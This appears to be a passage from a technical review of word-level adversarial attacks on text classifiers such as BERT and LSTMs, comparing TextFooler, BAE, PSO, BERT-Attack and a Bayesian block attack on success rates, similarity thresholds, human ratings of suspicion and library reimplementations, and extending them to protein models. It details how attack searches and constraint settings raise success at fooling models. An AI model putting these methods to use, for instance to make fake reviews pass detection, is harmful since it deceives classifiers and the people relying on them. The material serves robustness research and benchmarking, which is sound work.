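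The quality of altered reviews might matter for training. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's 7,382 altered reviews to the MR training data, the model's test accuracy fell, while adding TFAdjusted's 825 raised it slightly. The difference in the number of reviews could explain part of this, and neither set made the model significantly harder to attack.

TextFooler's code departs from its paper, so treating the constraints as part of the attack also raises the question of which version of the constraints to use. Hauser and colleagues kept the code's thresholds but changed the sentence check to compare each new version with the original text, as the paper's definition requires, instead of with the previous version. This change lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

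The dispute is easier to settle if we separate a constraint's two uses. During the search, it is a filter, and the attack's designer can choose any filter. When successes are counted, it is a scoring rule, and two attacks' success rates are comparable only if both use the same rule. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) propose a score based on this idea in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. Five people rate each altered text that fooled the model, and the text counts only if its average rating for similarity of meaning is at least 2.5 out of 4. They conclude that up to 70% of the examples attacks generate should be discarded. If an attack fooled the model on 90 of 100 texts and 70% of those were discarded, its success rate under this score would be 27%.

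This approach tests TextFooler with its own rules and counts any benefit they bring. It is expensive, and researchers still have to choose the pass mark. On the scale used by Herel and colleagues, 2.5 is halfway between "disagree" and "agree", which is more lenient than the "Agree" that Morris and colleagues required.

### Whether strict thresholds reject good examples

Morris and colleagues chose limits at which people agreed on average, so individual cases could differ. Hauser and colleagues object that TFAdjusted would discard some substitutions that people accepted, because they fall below the 0.9 and 0.98 limits.

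The ten randomly chosen attempts that Morris and colleagues print give some support to both sides. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "powerful enough" to "pompous enough", substitutions that TFAdjusted did not make and few readers would accept. But TFAdjusted also failed to change "passable date film" to "presentable date film", which some people would probably accept. In the one case where both succeeded, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted chose "clever traits".

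Hauser and colleagues tried intermediate limits, always comparing with the original text. Their strictest combination was still looser than TFAdjusted's.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

A reader who finds thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 too strict can therefore defend a higher success rate than TFAdjusted's, but none of these combinations comes near the 85% to 90% that TextFooler reached on the same texts.

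The looser settings may also admit many bad examples. Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual word changes, shown within a short stretch of text, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's changes averaged above 5, "Somewhat Agree". An attack usually makes several changes, and the researchers count it as valid only if every change is. If a share q of changes is valid and p(i) is the probability that an attack makes i changes, the share of valid attacks is roughly

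p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, which falls to 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. At these rates, about 4% of the collected TextFooler attacks and 1% of the BAE attacks would be valid.

These estimates are rough because the formula treats changes as independent. If good substitutions cluster in the same texts, the true share of valid attacks is higher than estimated. Hauser and colleagues expect it to be lower, because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even when each one is acceptable.

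Herel and colleagues blame the encoder more than the threshold. Encoders that learn largely by predicting a text's surroundings tend to give opposites high similarity scores, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in the same kinds of sentences. A strict similarity threshold can therefore reject a fair synonym and accept an antonym. They built an encoder from classifiers trained on labelled data and report 1.2 to 5.1 times as many successful attacks that human raters judged valid. If they are right, some of TFAdjusted's drop in attack success was avoidable.

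*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that participants produced a substantial number of meaning-preserving substitutions that fooled a classifier. Their texts read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but the participants needed far less computation. TFAdjusted's low success rates are therefore a poor estimate of how many valid attacks exist, since they also depend on its search method and list of substitutes.

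### How the question changes the rating

Jin and colleagues had got better results when they tested their own examples on people. They asked raters to label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of 100 MR reviews and 85% of 100 SNLI pairs. They also asked whether each altered text was similar to its original, dissimilar or ambiguous.

Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Their survey therefore asked about meaning and highlighted the changes. Hauser and colleagues likewise argue that when long documents differ in only a few words, raters won't examine the details unless someone points them out.

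Asking for a label may suit sentiment classification better than asking about meaning. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which alters the meaning but probably still sounds like praise. The 92% agreement is therefore compatible with the mediocre 3.37 that TextFooler's MR examples scored for meaning. The human evaluation in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) is less favourable on labels. TextFooler was generally the best of the attacks tested, but every method tended to fool the classifier partly by changing the sentiment.

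Surveys that ask directly about meaning give fairly consistent results. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports an average of 2.11 out of 4 for meaning preservation across word-based attacks. TextFooler's word changes averaged 3.47 out of 7 in the survey by Hauser and colleagues. Both averages are below the middle of their scales. The 2020 survey's average of 3.28 out of 5 is slightly above the middle, but none of the three reaches "agree".

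Results on suspicion are much less stable. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed workers one MR review at a time and asked them to score it from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it unaltered) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). TextFooler's versions averaged 2.24 and the originals 2.05, a difference that just missed statistical significance. BAE's versions averaged 2.68.

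Turning these scores into a yes-or-no answer gives very different percentages depending on the cut-off. The comparison with the originals helps to interpret them.

| Survey and rule | TextFooler's texts called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, yes or no | 57% | 19% |
| Tonni and colleagues, scores of 4 and 5 | 21% | 17% |
| Tonni and colleagues, scores of 2 to 5 | 65% | 61% |

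Tonni and colleagues note that the lower cut-off brings their results closer to those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose raters called 60% of altered texts computer-altered. The two surveys agree on altered texts only because the lower cut-off flags most texts, altered or not. It counts 61% of untouched reviews as suspicious, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues' raters called only 21% of originals computer-altered. With either cut-off, the share of texts counted as suspicious was only four points higher for TextFooler's versions than for the originals, compared with 38 points in the 2020 survey.

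The difference could have several causes. In the later survey, four in five texts were altered, some by an attack that inserts spelling mistakes, and a TextFooler sentence may look ordinary next to those. To check whether workers' expectations mattered, Tonni and colleagues told another group that most of the texts were altered. Average suspicion rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the original texts were still rated the least suspicious, and those altered by the spelling attack and BAE were still rated the most suspicious. Workers also disagreed often, with all three raters giving the same score to only 43 of 315 texts.

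A second paper by the same researchers, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), reused the 603 TextFooler reviews from their suspicion survey. Workers saw each review next to its original, with the changed words marked, and rated the distance between them from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.94, and a third of the reviews scored 4 or 5. An altered review may therefore seem fine on its own, but readers who can compare it with the original often find it quite different. Which judgment matters depends on the attack's purpose, since a fake review has to pass on its own, but a test of whether a classifier handles synonyms correctly requires the meaning to stay the same.

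Similarity limits like TFAdjusted's may do little to help the first kind of reader. Tonni and colleagues compared their suspicion scores with 11 automatic measures of how close an altered text is to its original and found almost no relationship, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.02. They then added a limit on predicted suspicion to TextFooler. A majority of raters preferred the new version for 18 of 23 texts chosen for their high predicted suspicion.

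The second paper adds rules that forbid TextFooler to change names, use the wrong form of a word or bring in foreign words, which stops swaps such as "china" (the country) to "porcelain". Average distance on a set of customer reviews fell from 2.82 to 2.54. However, Tonni and colleagues applied the rules only to texts that had scored 4 or 5, and used the new version only if its rating was better. With ratings this noisy, some of those texts would have scored better the second time even if they hadn't changed.

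## Shared attack libraries and what changed when attacks were rewritten, 2020–2025

TextAttack lets researchers change an attack's constraints without changing its search, so Morris and colleagues could use it to test TextFooler and the genetic algorithm under the same constraints. Before TextAttack, each attack had its own repository, and comparing two attacks meant getting two unrelated programs to work on the same model. But the attacks in TextAttack are rewritten versions, and some succeed much more or much less often than the published ones.

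### Old attacks from shared parts

TextAttack stores each published attack as a "recipe" made up of a goal, transformation, constraints and search method. The library launched with 16 recipes and now has 24, according to its current documentation. Of the original 16, eight use greedy search with word importance ranking, and four check sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Because recipes share so many parts, adding an attack often takes only one or two new ones. In a second paper about the library, Morris and colleagues give the example of a French version of PWWS that replaces the English WordNet with a French one.

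When attacks share components, fixing a component also fixes every attack that uses it. According to Morris and colleagues, attack programs commonly discarded the original text after splitting it into pieces, so an attack could replace part of a word with a whole word and turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack keeps the original text to prevent this. It also stores the victim model's output for each text it has tried, which makes the genetic algorithm five times faster.

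The recipes include three attacks from 2020 that later papers often use as baselines.

Zang, Qi and colleagues introduced the particle swarm attack, usually called PSO. It takes substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into small units called sememes. In TextAttack's version, one word can replace another if both have the same part of speech and sememe, and no similarity threshold applies. The search runs for up to 20 rounds on a swarm of 60 altered texts. In each round, it makes a new substitution in every text, then mixes that text with its own best version so far and with the best text in the swarm.

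BAE has four modes. It can replace a word with one that BERT suggests, insert a suggested word beside it, do either, or replace first and then insert.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) finds the words that most influence the victim model, then uses BERT to propose substitutes that fit the context. It can also work with the fragments into which BERT splits rarer words, whereas BAE keeps only whole words. Li and colleagues claim that it succeeds more often than earlier attacks and changes a smaller share of words.

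### Published and reproduced success rates

The appendix to the TextAttack paper compares five rewritten attacks with their published results, giving 18 pairs of success rates for the same attack, type of victim model and dataset. Nine pairs differ by less than three percentage points, five of the seven for TextFooler and four of the five for PSO. The other nine are below.

| Attack | Victim model | Dataset | Published | TextAttack | Reproduction gap |
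|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM | IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% | −24.0 |
| BAE | LSTM | MR | 70.2% | 74.4% | +4.2 |
| BAE | LSTM | IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% | +15.6 |
| BAE | BERT | MR | 48.3% | 61.5% | +13.2 |
| BAE | BERT | IMDB | 45.9% | 55.6% | +9.7 |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM | AG News | 72.5% | 83.4% | +10.9 |
| PSO | BERT | SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% | +12.9 |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% | +15.0 |
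| TextFooler | BERT | AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% | −7.2 |

DeepWordBug, an attack from 2018, makes spelling mistakes instead of swapping words.

The rewritten attack did better than the published one in 14 of the 18 pairs and worse in only three, so rewriting an attack doesn't necessarily produce a weak baseline. But Morris and colleagues took the older figures from the literature and ran their own versions on the library's victim models. A gap can therefore come from the attack, the model or the choice of texts, and the table doesn't show what the original programs would have scored on the same models.

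The IMDB results cover only 100 reviews because some attacks took more than four days to run on 1,000. Even with this small sample, chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. If TextFooler's true success rate on IMDB reviews were 85%, the probability of it succeeding on all 100 would be less than one in ten million.

### How far the explanations go

Morris and colleagues give a cause for the gaps in three of the attacks.

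The genetic algorithm in the table is a faster variant by Jia and colleagues with stricter language checks. The original algorithm ranks substitutes with a slow language model and keeps the best four, even if they fit badly. It compares each new word with the previous version of the text and can change the same word several times, so the meaning can drift. According to comments in TextAttack's source code, the faster variant chooses the allowed substitutes in advance, based on the original text. It rejects substitutes that make the passage much less probable than the original word did. These stricter checks probably lower the success rate, although they may not account for all 24 points. The share of words changed also fell from 14.7% to 4.0%, which suggests that TextAttack attacked full-length reviews, while Alzantot and colleagues had limited theirs to 100 words.

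Differences in the victim models' word vectors could explain why the rewritten BAE did better against LSTMs. Garg and Ramakrishnan trained their LSTMs on counter-fitted vectors, so swapping one synonym for another changes the network's input very little. TextAttack's LSTMs use ordinary vectors and should be easier to fool. But this doesn't explain why BAE also did 13.2 and 9.7 points better against BERT, and on MR the gap for BERT is three times as large as the gap for the LSTM. For BERT, a likelier cause is the sentence similarity check, since the rewritten BAE accepts a cosine of 0.936 where the original code required about 0.980. Nobody seems to have tested this by changing the threshold alone.

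PSO has more substitutes to choose from in TextAttack. Its creators made a separate HowNet synonym set for each of their three datasets, and the library merges these sets because users may bring any data. Morris and colleagues say this makes the attack "slightly more successful". That fits the film reviews, where PSO's success rate was already above 90% and rose by at most 2.7 points, but on SNLI it rose by 12.9. Extra synonyms may matter more on SNLI because the attack can change only the short hypothesis and had more room to improve.

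The paper offers no cause for the gaps in DeepWordBug or TextFooler.

On SNLI, TextFooler's published modification rate is 18.5%, but TextAttack reports 7.2% for the same attack, with almost the same success rate. TextAttack probably divides by the length of both sentences, although the attack can change only the second, the hypothesis. About one and a half changed words would be 18.5% of an eight-word hypothesis and 7.2% of a 21-word text, which is a plausible length for the pair. If TextAttack does this, anyone who measures a new attack over the hypothesis alone and compares it with TextAttack's rate for TextFooler would make the new attack look more than twice as intrusive as it is.

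### Ten search methods in three search spaces

Each recipe keeps its own constraints, so the reproduction table can't show which search method works best. Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to compare ten search methods in three fixed search spaces, which take substitute words from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet. All three spaces require substitutes to have the same part of speech as the original word, and set a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts. The embedding space also sets a minimum similarity between individual words.

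Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, using 1,000 texts from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. With three search spaces, that makes 15 settings. The main runs had no query limit, though the genetic algorithm and PSO stopped after 20 rounds. They then calculated how often each method would have succeeded with limits of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the other datasets.

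These are the results for BERT in the WordNet space, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63.2% (1,480) | 59.4% (69) | 49.6% (19) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% (9,674) | 65.8% (303) | 52.6% (49) |
| Word ranking by deletion | 54.3% (238) | 54.0% (40) | 46.7% (30) |
| Word ranking by PWWS | 58.2% (395) | 58.2% (71) | 49.1% (42) |
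| Words in random order | 53.9% (118) | 53.4% (24) | 46.2% (11) |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% (8,257) | 65.6% (1,063) | 52.2% (250) |
| PSO | 74.9% (28,971) | 65.4% (2,078) | 51.9% (975) |

Beam search with a width of eight tries every possible substitution, keeps the eight best texts, and repeats the process from each. Greedy search keeps only the best one.

Yoo and colleagues conclude that PSO and beam search succeed most often, which holds overall but not in every cell of the table. PSO's average lead of 1.2 points over beam search comes almost entirely from the long Yelp reviews. Averaged by dataset, the published rates put PSO 2.8 points ahead on Yelp and 0.1 ahead on the other two. Beam search therefore does about as well on short texts, with far fewer queries. It also changed the smallest share of words in the texts that every method attacked successfully.

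PSO performed well, which supports its published result. Yoo and colleagues credit both Zang and colleagues' PSO paper and the PWWS paper with comparing their searches to older ones in a consistent search space, but criticize both for testing too few alternatives.

Word ranking's advantage is that it uses fewer queries. If a text doubles in length, the number of queries roughly doubles for word ranking but quadruples for greedy and beam search. On Yelp, a million queries would produce about 4,200 successful attacks with ranking by deletion, 103 with beam search and 35 with PSO, not counting queries spent on failed attacks. Someone who needs thousands of altered reviews to train a model can easily accept a lower success rate. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend word ranking for texts longer than a few sentences, or when time is short.

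They recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences. Ranking words by deletion takes one model query per word before any substitute is tried, which is a large overhead on a short text. On SNLI, deletion ranking succeeded less often than plain greedy search in all three search spaces and needed more queries in two of them.

Ranking the words sometimes helps little. In the WordNet space, choosing words at random did almost as well. On Yelp in the HowNet space, however, random order succeeded on 72.3% of the reviews and ranking by deletion on 91.9%. A ranking that helps with one set of substitutes may therefore not help with another.

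### PWWS and the genetic algorithm in the benchmark

PWWS ranks words better than deletion does, but Yoo and colleagues question its value because it succeeds less often than plain greedy search and needs more queries than simpler rankings. They report an average advantage of 2.5% for greedy search. This seems to be a relative figure, since the published success rates differ by about 1.5 percentage points on average. PWWS also used more queries than greedy search in eight of the 15 settings.

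But all eight of those settings involve short texts. On Yelp, where texts are longer, PWWS needed about a quarter to a half as many queries as greedy search. Against BERT with HowNet substitutes, it also succeeded more often, at 95.1% with 1,300 queries compared with 93.2% with 3,668. For long texts, PWWS is a reasonable middle option between rankings that use few queries and searches that use many.

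The benchmark tests only how PWWS orders words. The complete attack has no similarity or part-of-speech constraint, so its success rate as a baseline could be much higher than the figures for its ordering method in the benchmark's search spaces.

The genetic algorithm used more queries than the wider beam search in 11 of the 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only one. It beat TextFooler's method of ranking words by deletion in 14 settings, which is consistent with the 2020 comparison in which it outperformed TextFooler's search. It also beat plain greedy search in ten. The genetic algorithm is therefore a stronger baseline for a new search method than TextFooler's search, but beam search is usually a better choice than either.

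### Settings chosen by the library

Some recipes omit or change parts of the attack they are named after. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API* explains that its PWWS recipe leaves out the original's substitutes for named entities, such as people and places, because choosing them requires the full dataset and its correct labels in advance. The BAE recipe includes only the original's word-replacement mode. Seq2Sick, an attack on systems that generate text, originally used the victim model's gradients, but TextAttack's version uses a greedy search instead. These choices are sensible for a general-purpose tool, but a user who runs an attack by name from the command line may never learn of them.

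The reproduction table omits PWWS and BERT-Attack, so it doesn't show how much the changes to them matter. Comments in TextAttack's source code suggest that the changes to BERT-Attack are considerable. One of BERT-Attack's creators explained in correspondence that they ran the attack and then discarded results with low sentence similarity, using a threshold of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. TextAttack uses a threshold of 0.2 for all datasets and applies it during the search.

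The timing of the similarity check can change the success rate even when the threshold is the same. Suppose BERT-Attack fools the model on 90 of 100 texts, but 30 of the altered texts are too dissimilar from their source texts. Filtering afterwards leaves 60 successes. A search that checks similarity as it goes can reject those 30 and keep looking, so it may find acceptable alternatives for some of them. TextAttack's threshold is also lower than the original's on long reviews. Both differences would tend to make TextAttack's version succeed more often than the original.

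A change to another default may have had the opposite effect, weakening the BERT-Attack baseline. TextAttack's recipe first took 48 candidates from BERT for each word, as in the original attack, and came with a warning that it was very slow. Later documentation gives the default as eight, to keep the running time manageable. Two papers could both report "BERT-Attack, TextAttack defaults" but use very different numbers of candidates, and a reader could only find out from the version number.

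Mistakes can spread the same way defaults do. An error in the greedy search with word ranking would affect eight of the original 16 attacks. The GitHub thread *a2t bug* is about a recipe for a later attack called A2T. A user who had run into the same problem was surprised that the report had been open since November, and the replies discuss a change to the greedy search that A2T shares with other recipes. In a less harmful case, the documentation for BERT-Attack describes it as "BAE-R, word replacement", a line that someone evidently copied from BAE.

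Even a flawed baseline gives comparable results across papers if they all use the same release and settings, and sharing the code lets anyone inspect the flaw. Sharing doesn't make the different recipes comparable with one another, though. The 2020 paper had promoted benchmarking them with a single command, but TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* advises against comparing them unmodified.

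### The same attack in OpenAttack

OpenAttack followed in 2021. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) counts 15 attacks in OpenAttack and 16 in TextAttack, and notes that OpenAttack can run several processes at once. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) says OpenAttack also supports attacks on whole sentences, and its team drew up a shortlist of attacks from both libraries. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) calls TextAttack's architecture relatively rigorous and OpenAttack's more flexible. TextAttack's stricter structure helps in a matched comparison because it lets a researcher give two attacks the same constraints.

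Those descriptions compare features rather than success rates, and they don't show which library's version of an attack is closer to the original. Two versions can differ widely, as they do for BAE. BAE's released code derives from TextFooler's, and TextAttack rebuilt the attack from shared parts. OpenAttack instead adapted its version from BERT-Attack's code, on the grounds that the two attacks are very similar, and its documentation links to TextAttack's recipe as the code for BAE.

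OpenAttack's version of BAE supports all four modes and by default only replaces words. Both libraries take up to 50 suggestions from BERT, but OpenAttack sets a threshold of 0.3 on BERT's prediction score, while TextAttack sets its minimum confidence to zero. TextAttack's developers learned from an email that BAE's creators filter out word fragments by checking suggestions against the vocabulary of GloVe, a set of word vectors. A researcher who takes BAE from one library and another attack from the other would be comparing results with different settings and different denominators, since OpenAttack divides by all inputs.

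### Parallel evidence from image attacks

Implementations of an attack are easier to compare in image research, because a formula can measure exactly how much an attack changes a picture. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Their program counts every call to the victim model and stops the attack when it reaches the limit. An attack's score measures how close it comes to the smallest successful changes found by any of the tested attacks, and 100% means that it always matches them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. The victim models, images and query limit were the same, so the difference probably comes from the two implementations and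 their settings. The paper says that such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the function that the attack tries to minimise. These scores aren't success rates, so the 65-point gap can't be compared with the gaps in TextAttack's table.

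## Text attacks as baselines on proteins and DNA, 2022–2026

In 2022, Lee and colleagues avoided mismatched constraints by running their new attack once for each baseline, under that baseline's own rules. They did the same on proteins with an adapted version of TextFooler. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of their results.

### How BBA searches

Lee and colleagues designed the Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA) to overcome a weakness of greedy attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler, which rank positions by importance at the start and then change each one at most once.

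Suppose a sequence has l positions, and position i has |C_i| options, counting the original word or amino acid. One greedy pass covers

|C_1| + |C_2| + … + |C_l| − l + 1

sequences, while the number of possible combinations is

|C_1| × |C_2| × … × |C_l|.

With five positions and four options each, a greedy pass tests the original sequence and three altered versions for each position, or 16 of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. The attack fixes its choice at each position before moving to the next, so it never tests whether an option it rejected early would have worked in combination with a later one.

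BBA can reach any of the 1,024, but it tries only some of them:

1. It splits the sequence into blocks of 40 words or 20 amino acids and deletes each block in turn. It starts with the block whose deletion changes the victim model's output most.
2. It tries some random combinations within that block and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts how close an untried sequence will come to fooling the victim model, and how uncertain that prediction is.
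3. It looks at sequences that differ from the best one so far in a single position, and shortlists the 100 that promise the largest improvement. From these it picks four that are unlike one another and runs the victim model on them.
4. It updates the Gaussian process and repeats step 3 until the block's query budget runs out, then moves to the next block. After the last block, it can rank the blocks again and start another round.

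The Gaussian process also learns which positions matter. It calculates the similarity of two sequences by multiplying factors of exp(−1/β_i), one for each position i where they differ, and estimates each β_i from the queries made so far. If two sequences differ only at position i and β_i is 5, their similarity is 0.82, so the model predicts nearly the same result for both. If β_i is 0.5, the similarity drops to 0.14, and the model treats the sequences as almost unrelated.

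In each round, a block's budget equals the number of alternatives to the original words or amino acids in it. In the example, that is 15, the same number of altered sequences that the greedy pass tries. Any advantage BBA has after one round must therefore come from choosing better sequences rather than trying more. Later rounds give it extra tries.

Once BBA has fooled the victim model, it searches for a sequence with fewer changes that still fools the model. It stops after a set number of queries without improvement.

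### Matching the rules of each baseline

Lee and colleagues gave BBA the same substitutes and query budget as each baseline. It used WordNet synonyms against PWWS and HowNet words against PSO. They took this practice from a 2021 paper by Maheshwary and colleagues, who also introduced LSH, another of the baselines. LSH is a greedy attack that uses fewer queries to rank words. It combines a separately trained attention model, which estimates which words matter, with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar items.

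TextFooler was harder to match because its sentence check depends on the current state of the text, so the list of permitted substitutes changes during the attack. Lee and colleagues made a version called TextFooler-fixed, which draws up the list once, from the original text. Across seven combinations of model and dataset, its success rate ranged from 0.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher than TextFooler's, so it is a fair substitute.

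Hauser and colleagues found that comparing texts with the original sharply cut TextFooler's success rate, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used a different check. They compared the whole altered text with the original, while TextFooler-fixed checks each substitute on its own, in an otherwise unchanged text. Five swaps that each pass this check could still produce a text that fails when checked as a whole. BBA and TextFooler-fixed both allow this, so comparing them is fair, but a stricter check would probably lower both success rates.

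### Results on text

The table shows results for BERT, with the baseline's figure first and BBA's second. Each test used 500 texts.

| Baseline | Dataset | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | AG News | 57.1% / 77.4% | 18.3% / 17.8% | 367 / 217 |
| PWWS | Yelp | 94.3% / 99.2% | 7.6% / 7.4% | 1,036 / 486 |
| TextFooler | AG News | 84.7% / 96.0% | 24.9% / 18.9% | 346 / 154 |
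| TextFooler | Yelp | 93.5% / 99.8% | 11.1% / 9.6% | 461 / 319 |
| PSO | AG News | 67.2% / 70.8% | 21.2% / 15.5% | 65,860 / 5,176 |
| PSO | Yelp | 98.8% / 98.8% | 10.6% / 8.2% | 86,611 / 283 |
| LSH, with WordNet | IMDB | 96.3% / 98.9% | 5.3% / 4.8% | 557 / 372 |
| LSH, with WordNet | Yelp | 92.6% / 98.8% | 9.5% / 8.8% | 389 / 271 |

Across all victim models and datasets, the paper makes 49 such comparisons on text. BBA had the higher success rate in 41 and tied in the other eight. Its largest lead was on Yelp reviews against a bigger version of BERT, where its success rate was 93.9% and TextFooler's was 68.8%.

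Six of BBA's eight ties were with PSO. Both attacks probably broke every text that HowNet's substitutes could break, so a better search could not have raised the success rate. This fits PSO's strong results in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues. On MR reviews, BBA matched PSO's 90.9% success rate with 403 queries per text instead of 6,299.

BBA's success rate on AG News ranged from 70.8% to 96.0%, depending on which attack's substitutes it used. The rate rose by 18.6 points when BBA switched from PWWS's substitutes to TextFooler's. Much of TextFooler's 27.6-point lead over PWWS in the baseline figures therefore probably comes from its substitutes rather than its search method.

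The matched rules make the success rates convincing, but Lee and colleagues didn't test beam search, which Yoo and colleagues had recommended for short texts two years earlier. They also set the length of BBA's clean-up stage separately for each comparison, allowing between 20 and 200 queries without an improvement, and don't explain how they chose these values. On Yelp, for example, the limit was 200 against PWWS and 20 against TextFooler.

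The allowance can't affect the success rate, because the clean-up starts only after an attack has succeeded, but it lets BBA use extra queries to change fewer words. With a suitable allowance for each test, BBA can beat a baseline on both query count and modification rate, and the baselines have no such setting. When Lee and colleagues varied the allowance on IMDB, BBA reached PWWS's modification rate with fewer queries, so its lead is real in at least that case. A researcher who uses BBA as a baseline on new data will have to pick an allowance, and a poor choice could easily make BBA appear to need too many queries or change too many words.

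BBA's results also depend on a smaller design choice, which is to query four varied candidates instead of the four most promising. Against an LSTM on AG News, BBA succeeded on 83.2% of the texts and PWWS on 78.3%. When Lee and colleagues had BBA query the four most promising candidates, its success rate fell to 74.3%. Against BERT, the same change lowered it by only 1.5 points. A re-implementation that left out this step could therefore rank BBA below PWWS on one victim model and barely change its success rate on another.

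### The texts that only one attack breaks

On AG News, BBA's lead over PWWS in modification rate is much clearer on the texts that both attacks broke. From the counts and averages that Lee and colleagues publish, we can also work out what share of the words each attack changed in the texts that only it broke. For BBA, the calculation is

(363 × 17.8 − 262 × 14.0) ÷ 101 ≈ 27.7.

| BERT on AG News | PWWS | BBA |
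|---|---|---|
| Words changed, all successes | 18.3% (267 texts) | 17.8% (363 texts) |
| Words changed, texts both broke | 17.8% (262 texts) | 14.0% (262 texts) |
| Words changed, remaining texts (calculated) | about 45% (5 texts) | 27.7% (101 texts) |

BBA changed about twice the share of words in the 101 texts that PWWS couldn't break as in the texts both attacks broke. Including those harder texts raised BBA's average and obscured most of its lead over PWWS. Against the LSTM, both attacks broke 349 texts and BBA broke only 27 that PWWS didn't, so the averages shifted less. BBA's lead grew from 1.0 point on all successes to 1.7 points on the shared ones.

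The same effect can make a weak baseline look better than it is. For example, a program with a hard-coded limit of two changed words per text would fail on every text that needs three, and its modification rate would be low because only the easy texts count. Averaging over the texts that both attacks broke removes this advantage, but it also ignores the texts that only the stronger attack could break. A paper should therefore report both the average over shared successes and the average over each attack's own successes, with the number of texts in each.

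### TextFooler on proteins

For the protein test, Lee and colleagues used EC50, a dataset that labels proteins at three levels. Level 0 labels whether a protein is an enzyme, level 1 divides enzymes into six main classes, and level 2 divides them into 65 subclasses. The victim models were three LSTMs, one for each level, with accuracies between 92.4% and 96.0%. The 500 test proteins averaged 411 amino acids, far longer than most of the texts.

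| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, success rate | 83.8% | 85.8% | 89.6% |
| BBA, success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler, amino acids changed | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| BBA, amino acids changed | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| TextFooler, queries | 619 | 584 | 538 |
| BBA, queries | 285 | 293 | 231 |

We can use the accuracies to convert these rates into counts. TextFooler failed on about 78 of 480 correctly classified proteins at level 0, 66 of 466 at level 1 and 48 of 462 at level 2. BBA failed on one protein at level 0, one at level 1 and none at level 2.

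The baseline in this table keeps the published TextFooler's search but little else. Amino acids have no counter-fitted word embedding and no parts of speech, and a sentence encoder can't compare two proteins. Lee and colleagues replaced TextFooler's rules for choosing substitutes with a single threshold on experimental exchangeability, the laboratory measure of how much a swap affects protein activity. Amino acids that pass the threshold count as "synonyms", and the search works as it does on text. TextFooler's missing division by π and its exemption for short texts shouldn't matter here, because both are part of the sentence check, which this baseline omits.

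BBA and TextFooler used the same synonyms, so if the threshold had left some proteins with no successful combination, BBA would have failed on them too. Its near-perfect score shows that almost every protein TextFooler failed on could be attacked successfully with the permitted substitutes, assuming the code gave both attacks the same lists.

TextFooler may have missed those combinations because a greedy search is poor at this task, or because of particular settings in the adapted program. TextFooler makes a single pass and stops, while BBA can go through the blocks again. TextFooler also skips a position if no substitute there lowers the model's confidence, even though such a change might help in combination with others. The threshold could also matter, since a strict one leaves fewer synonyms and gives a greedy attack fewer ways to recover from a bad early choice. With a looser threshold,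 TextFooler might also reach 99%, closing the gap without any change to either search. Lee and colleagues don't report results for other thresholds or for a greedy attack with a second pass, so the 10- to 16-point gap measures the difference between two complete programs at one setting.

They did vary BBA's block size at level 1, and the results show where its other two advantages come from.

| Block size | Success rate | Changed before clean-up | Changed after clean-up | Queries before clean-up | Queries after clean-up |
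|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 186 | 428 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 107 | 272 |
| 20 (used in the main test) | 99.8% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 105 | 293 |
| 80 | 100.0% | 25.1% | 2.6% | 57 | 403 |

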